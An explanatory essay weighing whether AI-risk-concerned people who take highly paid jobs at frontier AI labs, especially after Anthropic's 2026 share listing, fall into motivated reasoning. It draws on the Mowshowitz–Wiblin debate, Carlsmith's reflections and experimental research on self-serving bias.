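# Motivated reasoning when people worried about AI risk take well-paid jobs at AI labs

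## What is the worry, and how much money is at stake?

Some people who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, work for the companies that build it, hoping to make it safer from the inside. Their jobs also pay extremely well. In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public, and thousands of its employees became rich on paper. Critics worry that pay, status and company culture distort these people's judgment about whether their work does good. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued this in a 2024 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

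Both the critics and at least some of the companies believe that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Anthropic warned prospective investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Someone who holds this belief may get a job offer from a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Joe Carlsmith described his own choice to take such a job in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he wrote about how AI might escape human control. He left to help design the document that sets out Claude's character and conduct. He thought the job might be the best way for him to help, but he wasn't sure he had made the right decision, and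 he was less sure than he wanted to be that Anthropic does more good than harm.

Much depends on the job. Safety work aims mainly to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI, while capabilities work mainly makes AI models more powerful. According to 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), work that reduces risk includes alignment research (getting models to do what people intend), designing policies for releasing models safely, and protecting model files against theft. People who scale models up or improve their architecture do capabilities work. Sales and marketing staff also help make AI more powerful, though less directly, because a more successful company can build faster. On this view, the vast majority of jobs at a frontier lab mainly speed up progress towards very powerful AI.

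Safety work is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Many researchers class this as an alignment technique, but it also made models more useful and so arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people disagree sharply about which research does. People who want to count their own job as safety work can usually find an argument that it is, and that argument may be correct.

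### Motivated reasoning and its look-alikes

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the modern account in a 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. She distinguished wanting an accurate answer from wanting a particular one. People who want a particular answer draw on memory and argument selectively. Kunda also held that they cannot believe whatever they please, because they need a case that would seem reasonable to themselves and to others.

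A programmer who badly wants a program to work will still find out soon enough if it crashes. There is no such check on whether a year of work at a frontier lab raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe, and thoughtful people disagree about it. Someone who wants the job can therefore nearly always find a respectable case for taking it.

Rationalization is finding respectable reasons for a choice made on other grounds. An engineer is rationalizing if she accepts an offer for the salary and only afterwards works out how the job helps humanity. If she is still undecided but questions the arguments for the job less closely because she wants the salary, she is engaging in motivated reasoning. In practice, people move from one to the other. A common warning sign of both is suspicious convergence, where the option that is best for oneself also seems to be best for the world. Some well-paid jobs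 really are useful, so such convergence is only a reason to check the argument again.

Outsiders cannot tell whether lab employees reasoned badly just from seeing that they are at ease with their work. The employees may have undergone value drift, a gradual change in what people believe or care about, caused by their surroundings rather than by reasons they would endorse. Drift doesn't require wanting a particular answer, so someone who spends five years among calm colleagues may grow calmer even if they own no shares in the lab. Carlsmith takes this danger seriously and plans to stay in touch with people who hold a range of views, but he won't promise in advance that nothing he learns will move him closer to his colleagues' views. That seems right, because colleagues may have good arguments and employees see evidence that outsiders do not. A change of mind after joining is therefore weak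 evidence of either drift or motivated reasoning.

Selection can produce agreement within a lab without anyone changing their mind, because labs hire, and attract applications from, people who already think well of them. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. The question may well screen out some people who come for the money, but it also favors candidates who know what to answer, and Fore mentions that some applicants spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. Separating selection from motivated reasoning requires knowing what people believed before they applied. Such a record exists for Carlsmith, who published many of his core views on AI before he joined.

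A person has a conflict of interest when their private gain depends on a judgment that others trust them to make impartially. The term describes the person's position and implies nothing about how they think. A judge who owns shares in a company that appears before her has a conflict however fair she is, and she may recognize it and correct for it. Carlsmith says he has a conflict because equity could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He intends to arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave, or watch the shares lose value. Anthropic's governance also addresses this concern. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares, describes a trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees generally have the power to elect a majority of the board.

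An employee may also stay as frightened as ever but stop talking about it in public. According to 80,000 Hours, until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that they had signed. Carlsmith negotiated his terms with Anthropic beforehand. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He grants that informal pressure could still shape what he writes. Employees who are still worried but keep quiet will tell friends something different from what they publish, while those who have persuaded themselves not to worry will say the same thing in both places.

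### The sums

According to Fore, Anthropic was advertising base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 in August 2026 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. Labs can offer even more in equity, which is company shares, or rights to them, given as part of pay. Its value rises and falls with the company's. Nonprofits and government institutes, the usual alternatives for someone who wants to work on AI risk, have no shares to offer.

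Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price its staff held shares worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees, and at least 400 early hires held $100 million or more (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). The investment firm Hill put the number of people with more than $100 million at 598.

These figures leave out the seven founders, whose stakes were worth about $19.9 billion each. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, also reported a larger total of about $433 billion, which includes the founders and uses the first day's closing price of $97.17.

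It is unclear how much of the employee stock belongs to former staff. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports from the company's filings that employees held around 1.8 billion options (rights to buy a share at a fixed price) at an average of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other share awards. After subtracting the cost of exercising the options, these awards are worth roughly $235 billion at $83 a share. This is close to the published estimate of $232 billion, so that estimate is probably based on them. But Cameron also writes of "current and former employees" becoming paper millionaires. If some of the awards belong to people who have left, dividing by 5,300 overstates the average. Counting any shares that staff already owned outright would raise it.

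The mean is a poor guide to what a typical employee held, because a few very large holdings pull it up. According to estimates in Sen (2026), *Anthropic IPO turns over 5,000 employees into millionaires*, about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million, nearly 2,800 held more than $10 million and around 600 held more than $100 million. The median holding was therefore near $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean. The 2,500 or so employees with less than $10 million together held at most $25 billion, about 11% of the total.

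Ten million dollars is still about 25 years of base pay at the top of the advertised range. If the estimates cover only current staff, at least 1,800 of the people above $10 million had been at Anthropic for less than two years, because the company had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024.

A new hire does not receive those gains, because she gets shares at roughly the market price and profits only if the price climbs further. By contrast, someone with options at $2.91 saw the share price reach more than 28 times what they would pay. Someone who joined when the company was valued at $965 billion, the most recent figure in June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*), saw that valuation rise by about 55%, to $1.5 trillion, by the listing. So a person weighing an offer today faces a much smaller temptation than one would expect from the headlines.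 However, colleagues who did make those gains will interview her, and she will hear their opinion of the company every day.

### What advice to delay could cost

Suppose an employee holds $44 million in shares. She advises her company to delay a model, the company agrees, and the share price falls by 20%. She loses $8.8 million, more than twenty years of base pay at the top of the advertised range. The same fall costs other holders more or less according to their stake:

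| Holding | Position among Anthropic staff at the listing | Loss if the price falls by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | About 5,100 people held more | $200,000 |
| $10 million | Roughly the median | $2 million |
| $44 million | The mean | $8.8 million |
| $100 million | About 600 people held more | $20 million |

The 20% is invented, and the example also favors the critics by assuming that one employee's advice settles a release, which it rarely does. If she has a 1% chance of changing the decision, her expected loss is $88,000, around a quarter of a year's base pay. Ordinary trading changes her wealth by far more. In the first days after the listing, Anthropic's shares fell from $97.17 to about $88, which would have cut the value of her holding by nearly $5 million without a delay to any model.

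Caution does not always lower a company's share price. A disaster after a hasty release would hurt shareholders too, and investors might reward a company for avoiding one. Caution conflicts with shareholders' interests when the harm would fall mostly on other people, or would come later than investors care to look. Shareholders then lose money from the delay right away, while everyone shares the benefit.

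An employee could reduce her financial stake by selling shares, as far as the company's rules allow, and an employer could remove the stake for its model evaluators by paying them in cash instead of shares. Planning to give the money away doesn't remove the conflict, because a donor who has chosen good causes for her shares still wants the price to go up, and now has an unselfish reason to want it. Carlsmith points out that anyone outside the labs with investments tied to AI has a weaker and less direct version of the same interest.

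### Rewards that are not money

Even a person who owned no shares would have reasons to want the job to be a good one. Frontier labs are prestigious, and the work is interesting. Carlsmith calls designing Claude's character "a technical and philosophical challenge unprecedented in the history of our species". That may be true, but being able to describe a job that way would also appeal strongly to a philosopher.

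Lab jobs also offer inside knowledge. Staff can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders, and they see where the technology is heading before the public does. Someone who has worried about AI for a decade may find that hard to give up. A lab with many safety researchers also offers friends who share one's fears, and it is harder to conclude that the lab does harm when that means one's friends are contributing to it. Carlsmith accepts that having so many of these people at Anthropic risks group-think and may make people less willing to speak out against the company.

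These rewards are harder to set aside than shares, because most of them are also sound reasons for taking the job. Access to the best models improves safety research. Skills, contacts and reputation are career capital, which makes a person's later work more effective wherever she does it. An employee can sell her stock and see whether her opinion changes, but she cannot give up the access and the colleagues without leaving the job. Critics outside the labs have similar attachments. A researcher at an organisation that campaigns against the labs may owe her standing, her grants and most of her friendships to the view that the labs are dangerous, and she would lose a lot by changing her mind.

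## Why does Zvi Mowshowitz call the usual reasons for joining self-deception, and what are the replies?

Zvi Mowshowitz writes about AI on his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. In 2024 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked him whether people worried about AI should work at the labs. In that interview, *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he harshly criticized the plan of doing capabilities work on the next frontier model, while believing that such models endanger everyone, to gain career capital or be a good influence on the lab. "That is just fooling yourself," he said. He estimated that hundreds or low thousands of people do such work, and urged listeners not to join them. He was fairly relaxed about other plans.

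Mowshowitz accepts safety jobs if the applicant has checked that the lab does real safety work and that her own work won't in effect make models more powerful. He also thinks it is reasonable to consider a job at Anthropic for someone who investigates the company herself and would quit immediately if it asked her to do something bad. He calls himself a moderate because he knows reasonable people who would refuse any involvement with any lab.

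Mowshowitz's argument assumes that pushing the frontier forward is harmful. He says it fails for anyone who disagrees, so his charge of self-deception applies only to people who share his fears and take the job anyway. When Wiblin asked him for the best case for speed, he said that a careful lab with a large lead might handle the dangerous stage better. He added that slowing down might create an overhang, in which unused computing power piles up and progress later comes in a rush.

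His view of the companies has not softened. In August 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he ranked Anthropic above OpenAI for responsibility but still below the minimum he would accept. This is in slight tension with his exception for Anthropic, but he was discussing the companies' behavior, not careers, so it would be a stretch to read the remark as a change of advice.

### An answer that suits the applicant

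According to Mowshowitz, the job would make an applicant richer than anything else she could do and would interest her more, but it also looked like one of the worst things she could do for the world. He found it odd that people's arguments for joining still concluded that the world needed her to take it. This is an example of suspicious convergence, which Lewis (2016) illustrates in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* with Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor tells him that she cares about human welfare instead, he concludes that the opera is best for that too.

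Lewis objects on statistical grounds that the job someone would like most is unlikely to also be the one that does the most good. Suppose she ranks twenty jobs by how much she would like them and again by how much good they do. If the two rankings are unrelated, the chance that one job tops both is one in twenty. A loose relation raises the chance, but usually not by much, because many other jobs are nearly as likeable as her favourite and one of them will probably do better on whatever else makes a job useful. Trade-offs also appear at the extremes. People who run fast tend to throw well, but elite runners and elite throwers are different people who train differently.

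It is less surprising that one job is best both for the person taking it and for the world when she has few options, or when jobs that are better for her also tend to be better for the world. Both conditions partly hold for a safety researcher, since few employers can offer her frontier models to study, and the access that attracts her to the job also improves her research. They hold much less well for a software engineer who could work almost anywhere. The weaker claim that a job pays well and does some good also requires much less of a coincidence.

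Lewis points out that Oliver could be biased and still be right. He suggests that one sign of bias is a big change of belief that changes nothing else. Suppose an engineer wanted to work at OpenAI before she had heard of AI risk. If she becomes convinced that AI might kill everyone and still wants the same job, now for new reasons, she should be suspicious of those reasons. Lewis was suspicious of his own decision to stay in medicine for much the same reason.

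Some people who defend capabilities work have no lab job to protect. Wiblin mentioned those who think computing power sets the pace of AI and that work on the models therefore hardly matters. Mowshowitz believed they were sincere, but asked why they weren't trying to slow the hardware. Wiblin thought the chip industry was probably too big for one person to affect. He added that he owned shares in several chip companies, though he would like chip progress to slow.

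### Who changes whom

One argument for joining, which Wiblin raised but was sceptical of, is that if everyone who fears AI stays away from the labs, the labs will employ only people who don't. Mowshowitz thinks the lab will change the newcomer's views, rather than the other way round. Her stock options give her a reason to change her mind, her colleagues are enthusiastic, and she spends every day trying to make the models better. If she is still there after three years, he won't believe that she still holds the views she arrived with.

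She may also keep her opinion but never voice it. Mowshowitz says she learns not to be too loud and waits for a right moment to speak that never comes, so the lab has just gained another worker. Wiblin agreed that this is likely, because she will always have a plausible reason to wait until she has more influence.

Mowshowitz thinks that if a worried employee speaks up, her colleagues won't take her seriously, because someone who really believed the work might kill everyone would not be doing it alongside them. This is a good point about capabilities staff but a weak one about safety researchers, since you would expect people with those fears to do safety work. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character, wrote that the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in that. So it is possible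 to take a lab job and state the fear in public. But he wrote this before he started, and Mowshowitz is predicting what people will say three years into the job.

Mowshowitz relies on what he has seen and on *Immoral Mazes*, his book-length series about how organisations change the people in them, and offers no measurements. Some insiders report similar pressure. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies what goes on inside models (interpretability), told Wiblin in 2025 that he can hold a very different view from the people around him, but that it takes active effort. He advises anyone who finds this as hard as he does to avoid labs that care less about safety. An Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's post thought that equity distorts judgment far less than social and professional surroundings do, and less than living in Berkeley or San Francisco does.

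### Would you do it in a tobacco company?

To get past what he sees as excuses, Mowshowitz asks people whether they would take a job that did similar harm, but visibly and to living people. He thinks nobody would accept the argument "I'll work for Philip Morris now so that I can do good later", and that no animal advocate would join a factory-farming company to argue from within for slightly bigger cages.

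Wiblin replied that nobody knows exactly how dangerous AI is, so people at a lab may change their minds as evidence comes in, whereas lunchtime conversation is unlikely to persuade a meat company to oppose eating meat. Mowshowitz granted that this made the plan "marginally less crazy" but thought the parallel with factory farming mostly held. Wiblin's reply does seem to weaken the parallel, because uncertainty gives an insider a better chance of persuading her colleagues, though it also makes it easier for them to change her mind.

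Wiblin also gave a real example. He had heard of animal advocates who took ordinary jobs in animal agriculture, learned how people in the industry think, and then used what they learned at advocacy organisations. Mowshowitz said the thought made him sick but conceded that it might even be the right move for someone confident of sticking to the plan. So the test does not rule out joining a harmful industry to learn from it.

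The test's result also depends on what a frontier lab is compared to. If it is like a cigarette company, almost nobody should work there. If it is more like a badly run nuclear power station, it needs good safety engineers, and the critics' complaint is about the people who want to build more reactors. The test mainly identifies people who already think their own work does harm.

Mowshowitz also thinks it is wrong to do serious harm now in the hope of doing good later, even for people who are not deceiving themselves. He accepts flying by private jet if the passenger pays at once to offset the carbon, but not if she promises to campaign for the climate once she is rich. He would not forbid every job that does any harm. But if about 2,000 people have the most destructive job in the world, he says, asking someone to build her career elsewhere is asking very little.

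A person could reject this moral rule and still accept the warning about self-deception. She might think that enough good later can justify harm now, yet doubt that she would ever do that good. Wiblin suggested that the two are connected, because a strict rule leaves people less room to rationalize terrible things.

Carlsmith starts from a similar worry. Someone who joins an institution will by default strengthen whatever it does, so if it does net harm, she probably will too. But her own work may have the opposite effect, so he thinks working at Anthropic could be right even if the company did net harm. He knows people at institutions he considers worse than Anthropic whose work seems to him both useful and morally permissible.

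That last judgment is Carlsmith's intuition about people he knows, which is the kind of evidence Mowshowitz would distrust. But Carlsmith's logical point doesn't depend on it, because an engineer who stops thieves from copying a dangerous model may reduce risk even if her employer increases it. Mowshowitz already allows for this when he considers safety jobs acceptable, so Carlsmith's argument does little to justify the job of a capabilities researcher who thinks her own project is harmful.

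### What one more researcher adds

Wiblin's best argument for a spell in capabilities work was that far more people build AI than make it safe, so one extra builder speeds up capabilities work by a smaller fraction than one extra safety researcher speeds up safety work. If there are 2,000 frontier builders, which is Mowshowitz's figure, and 400 safety researchers, a number chosen for illustration, a new builder adds 0.05% to capabilities work and a new safety researcher adds 0.25% to safety work. Someone who builds for two years and then does safety work for two years therefore seems to do much more good than harm.

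That holds only if 1% more building does less than five times as much harm as 1% more safety work does good. Mowshowitz doubted that it does. He said that safety researchers at different labs pool their results, so a new hire on OpenAI's safety team adds to a large shared effort, whereas OpenAI's builders were more or less alone at the front of the race. Both men had little evidence, but Mowshowitz guessed that even hiring one safety researcher and one builder on the same day would do more harm than good, and Wiblin guessed the opposite.

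Waiting makes the trade worse. The builder may lose interest in safety work, or the lab may not let her move to it. One more safety researcher will also contribute less once the field has grown.

Another common defence is replaceability, the claim that someone else will do the job if she turns it down. Mowshowitz answered that labs hire everyone they can find above a certain level of ability, so a new recruit adds to the team without displacing anyone. 80,000 Hours also thinks the defence is weak. The lab presumably offered her the job because it expected her to do it better than the next candidate, and high pay and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent. In 2024 OpenAI had fewer than 1,000 employees, and Anthropic is now more than five times that size. One engineer is therefore a smaller share of the total, but a company that pays this much for staff probably still cares about losing one.

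Career capital is harder to dismiss. 80,000 Hours thinks that for many people, working at a frontier lab is some of the best preparation for a career in AI safety. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that former lab employees find good jobs and that a wide range of people respect their opinions. Mowshowitz thinks people can learn nearly as well at almost any other company that builds with AI, while doing far less harm. He also doubts that a prestigious employer matters much to anyone with real skills. On this view, the career benefit of joining a lab is only what someone would learn there beyond what they would learn in their next-best AI job.

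The argument for joining to build career capital has also weakened over time. Ben Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, said in May 2026 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* that career capital counts for less if the most important years for AI are close. It still counts for something, because a year of training that raises someone's productivity by 20% makes up for the lost year in about five years, and Todd suggests planning over five to ten. But someone who builds AI now and plans to switch later does the harm straight away, and has less time to make up for it if the most important years come soon.

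### Safety work on the inside

The strongest replies defend jobs that Mowshowitz already accepts. 80,000 Hours recommends some lab jobs because safety researchers there have better tools and work close to the people building the systems they are trying to make safe. It treats changing a lab's culture as a possible bonus and does not recommend joining mainly for that reason.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he once assumed a company would already be doing anything profitable and would block anything else, leaving a safety team with little to do. At DeepMind he found many useful measures that nobody opposed but nobody had time for. He said a few senior people win decision-makers' trust by giving calm technical advice, and most of the others support them with research and working code. He added that a technique is more likely to be adopted if it works without side effects, costs little to run,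 and doesn't force other teams to change their systems.

This kind of insider doesn't have to wait for a dramatic moment to object, and she isn't asking the company to stop. Nanda's account makes it plausible that insiders can get a cheap monitoring tool adopted, but it gives much less reason to think they could delay a profitable model.

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, imagines a worse employer, a company that is in a rush and cares little about AI escaping human control. Ten of its employees care a lot. They have perhaps 3% of its computing power and must avoid anything that slows their colleagues down. Shlegeris thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially, and he usually advises safety staff not to leave a company that has few of them. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where one more such person matters less because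 there are already many. Mowshowitz also singled out Anthropic as a company where a job might be acceptable.

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety at DeepMind, disputed the details in the comments on *Ten people on the inside*. He thought almost every useful safety measure disturbs other people's work, and that the group would probably get closer to 0.3% of computing power. He also doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would have the political skill to succeed. Shlegeris agreed that some of them would need an unusual amount of it.

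Nanda doesn't mind that safety work can also make models more capable. He told Wiblin that safety research that doesn't improve a model's capabilities at all is probably bad safety research, because a model that does what people want is also a better product. He would ask whether a project helps safety more than it helps capabilities in general.

### What insiders have achieved

OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 that staff can influence a lab's decisions. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, employees who disagreed were willing to take jobs elsewhere. Altman came back, and Wiblin thought their willingness to leave may have had a large influence on that. But a large part of the workforce was acting together against the board, and anyone with equity had a financial reason to join in, so the episode is weak evidence of what a worried minority could do to slow the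 company down.

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is better evidence that worried insiders can have influence. The company published it in 2023, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. 80,000 Hours thinks it influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which produced similar frameworks within about a year. The timing fits, though outside pressure could have led all three companies to write them. The frameworks do seem to affect what people work on. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that colleagues took much more interest in preparing safeguards when DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for skill at cyberattacks.

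A company can withdraw commitments it made voluntarily. According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026), Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and the organisers of a later statement against the company criticised it for this. Mowshowitz's blog reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, supported the change. Karnofsky thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and that stated aims work better. He was not at the company when it made the commitments.

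Whether this reflects value drift or experience, it shows that a person who worries about AI may not argue for stricter promises after joining a lab. Carlsmith had already written in 2025 that he distrusted hopes that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing at crippling cost to its business.

Several safety-focused employees resigned from OpenAI in 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, had helped to lead its Superalignment team, and he announced that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the Superalignment mission", in a post collected in Gwern's *'Anthropic' directory*. Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* disagreed about how many had left in protest. One counted about six who criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left, while Shlegeris said that most of the people he had spoken to left labs because the work was unpleasant and they expected to do better research elsewhere. But some people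 did keep their fears through years at a lab and then quit, so the change of mind Mowshowitz predicts is not inevitable, although nobody has counted those who changed their minds and stayed.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had committed a "breach of trust" by breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. If he is right, a safety researcher can be dismissed for helping outsiders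 check the company, whereas OpenAI's account would make this a case about confidentiality rather than dissent. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety, an effect the messages could have whichever account is true.

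## Does money distort the judgment of people who mean well?

Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic started an argument over this question. One commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking equity, since he would lose a great deal of money if his own work on Claude suggested that further training was unsafe. Drake Thomas, who was on Anthropic's pretraining team in October 2024, replied that he held equity and that it hardly affected his decisions. He said he doesn't notice his shares influencing him when he argues inside the company for something that would cost it money. He thinks that if wealth drove his decisions, he would put much more effort into reducing his taxes. He also found it easy to make a binding pledge to give half of his equity to charity.

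Another commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Thomas agreed that outsiders should take this risk seriously. He said he thinks he is biased by his social circle, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being in the know. But he felt sure that the value of his shares contributed only "a tiny tiny fraction" of his total bias.

Thomas's point about taxes is the most useful because it concerns behavior that others could check. But it mainly suggests that he isn't greedy, and someone who is careless about tax can still accept too readily arguments that her employer does good. In a separate comment, Thomas wrote that company leaders can give self-serving accounts of events without feeling that they are deceiving anyone. If so, he could do the same without noticing.

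Thomas acknowledged that the pledge doesn't settle the matter. He added that his own shares hardly change his charitable interest in Anthropic's success, because his colleagues hold far more and will give to similar causes. But that means anyone who cares about those causes has a reason to want the company to do well, even if they own none of its stock.

Carlsmith, who had already acknowledged the conflict in his post, told the first commenter that equity might bias an employee's beliefs or give her a reason to act against them. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly for what he could donate and partly for his own security and his family. Adam Scholl put a similar question to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Scholl guessed that few people would lose more money if AI development paused. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell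 all of her shares, partly because they carry voting rights. He has also written that he did not mean to deny that the conflict is affecting his views. A confident denial would be harder to defend, since nobody can settle the question by introspection.

### Experiments with students and auditors

Comparing lab employees with outsiders can't separate the job's effect on employees' judgment from the differences that led them to take the job. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people to sides at random. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave 94 pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each student privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy, before the pair tried to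 settle.

Half of the pairs learned their roles before reading the file. In these pairs, the motorcyclist's guess was on average $18,555 higher than the driver's, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles only after reading, the gap was $6,936 and 6% failed to settle. Both groups knew their side when they guessed and had the same reason to be accurate, so the difference must come from how they read the evidence. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) likewise concludes that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

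They also reviewed an attempt to warn students about the bias. The warning did not shrink the gap, because students expected the other side to be biased but did not allow for their own bias. This suggests that introspection is a poor way to judge one's own impartiality.

The main result has held up. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results. Stark and Milyavsky randomly assigned 468 students from twelve American law schools to represent one side of an injury claim, and also found self-serving judgments.

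Some evidence also comes from real pay negotiations. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a study in Pennsylvania, where teachers' unions and school boards each listed the districts they considered comparable to their own. The districts on the unions' lists paid about $700 a year more on average than those on the boards' lists. However, negotiators may have given the answers that suited their case without believing them.

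*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people believe their own slanted judgments. Participants valued a fictional company while playing its buyer, its seller or an auditor working for one of them. The auditors gave a public valuation and then a private one, and the experimenters paid them to make the private one match the view of impartial experts. The private valuations still favored the client, which suggests that the auditors believed what they had said in public. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment of this kind in which the sellers' auditors valued the company about 30% higher than the buyers' auditors did.

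Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman suggest that arguments a person has made in one role come to mind more easily in the next. An auditor who has just told a client how much her firm can help it succeed will remember those arguments when she judges whether the client is likely to survive. Lab employees often switch roles in a similar way. A safety researcher may spend the morning persuading a candidate that the company is the best place to reduce risk, and the afternoon judging whether its new model is safe to release.

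Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of money more directly in *Bribing the Self*. They asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a client and paid a bonus for recommending a particular one. Advisers recommended that investment more often when they learned about the bonus before evaluating the two options than when they learned about it afterwards. Everyone knew about the bonus before giving advice, so the timing should not have mattered if advisers were knowingly giving biased advice for the money. Those who had already formed an opinion seem to have found it harder to convince themselves that the option with the bonus was better.

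Most people who consider a lab job are like the advisers who learned about their incentive first, because they know about the high pay before they have worked out whether the job does good.

### How far the experiments carry over

A student in the lawsuit experiment spent about half an hour on the case and stood to gain a few dollars. An Anthropic employee may have millions at stake and spends years in the role, which might make the bias much larger. But she has also had years to hear objections and knows that the decision matters, which might reduce it. The experiments don't measure which effect is bigger. In them, sincere people misjudged evidence in their own favor even when they were paid to be accurate, an incentive lab employees don't have for their beliefs about extinction.

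They also give Thomas some support. The students and auditors had very little money at stake, so much of the bias probably came from having a side. In a 2013 study of mock trials, Engel and Glöckner found that the bias persisted after people gave up their role and had nothing left to gain. They suspect it comes from fitting the evidence into one coherent story rather than from wanting to win. If so, a lab employee who sold all her shares would keep much of her bias, and a campaigner who had never owned any could be just as biased in the other direction.

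The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed many lab researchers off the record, told Zershaaneh Qureshi about another social pressure in June 2026. She said "doomer" has become an insult in Silicon Valley for people who want to slow AI down, and that the label steers impressionable young people away from safety work. Technical safety research seems to suffer less, partly because famous AI pioneers have raised the alarm. These are one reporter's impressions and can't show how common such pressure is, but someone who wanted to avoid the insult would have a reason to play down the danger even if the job were unpaid.

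### Dangerous jobs and quiet employees

*The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (Akerlof and Dickens, 1982) models how workers might come to believe that a dangerous job is safe. It assumes that workers dislike being afraid and have some choice over what they believe. A worker who decides that her job is safe no longer feels afraid, but she won't buy safety equipment if it later comes on the market. She deceives herself only if the relief outweighs the harm the mistake is likely to do her.

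Suppose believing that her job is safe gives a worker relief worth $3,000 a year to her. She has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost her $200,000, and equipment that prevents it costs $500 a year. Refusing the equipment saves her $500 but exposes her to an expected loss of $2,000, so the mistaken belief costs her $1,500 a year. The relief is worth twice that, so she chooses to believe that the job is safe.

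The mistake would harm an engineer at a frontier lab even less. She might die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else, but her own opinion barely changes the chance of one, so being wrong adds almost nothing to her own risk. She still gets all of the relief, and she can keep a job she likes. The model therefore predicts more self-deception at a lab than in a factory. But it is only a model, and people aren't entirely free to choose what to believe because, as Kunda points out, they need a reasonable case for it.

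The model only partly fits what lab employees tell other people. Sun found that almost everyone she interviewed expected AI to destroy many jobs, and some researchers think it might kill everyone, yet they keep building it. Their stated reasons included optimism, a belief that the technology is inevitable, and a wish to secure their own future before a "permanent underclass" forms. They have not persuaded themselves that AI is safe. If they are deceiving themselves, it is more likely about whether their own work makes things better or worse, which is much harder to check.

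Money can also change what employees do without changing what they think. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Call, Kedia and Rajgopal studied companies that had misstated their accounts. These companies gave ordinary employees more stock options while they were misreporting, and those that gave more were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. The employees may have convinced themselves that nothing was wrong, or they may have known and kept quiet to protect their options. The study can't separate these explanations, and the companies did not grant options at random. It concerns accounting fraud, which breaks known rules, whereas a worried lab employee may have no broken rule to report.

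80,000 Hours describes a similar effect at frontier labs, which often structure pay to reward people for staying, at least for the first few years. Some employees stay longer than they think they should. Their judgment about the job may be sound, but they don't act on it.

### Silence and resignation

Former OpenAI employees who refused to sign agreements not to criticize the company could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice in May 2024 after a public outcry. Anthropic also once had secret non-disparagement agreements, which Carlsmith thinks was bad. It has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

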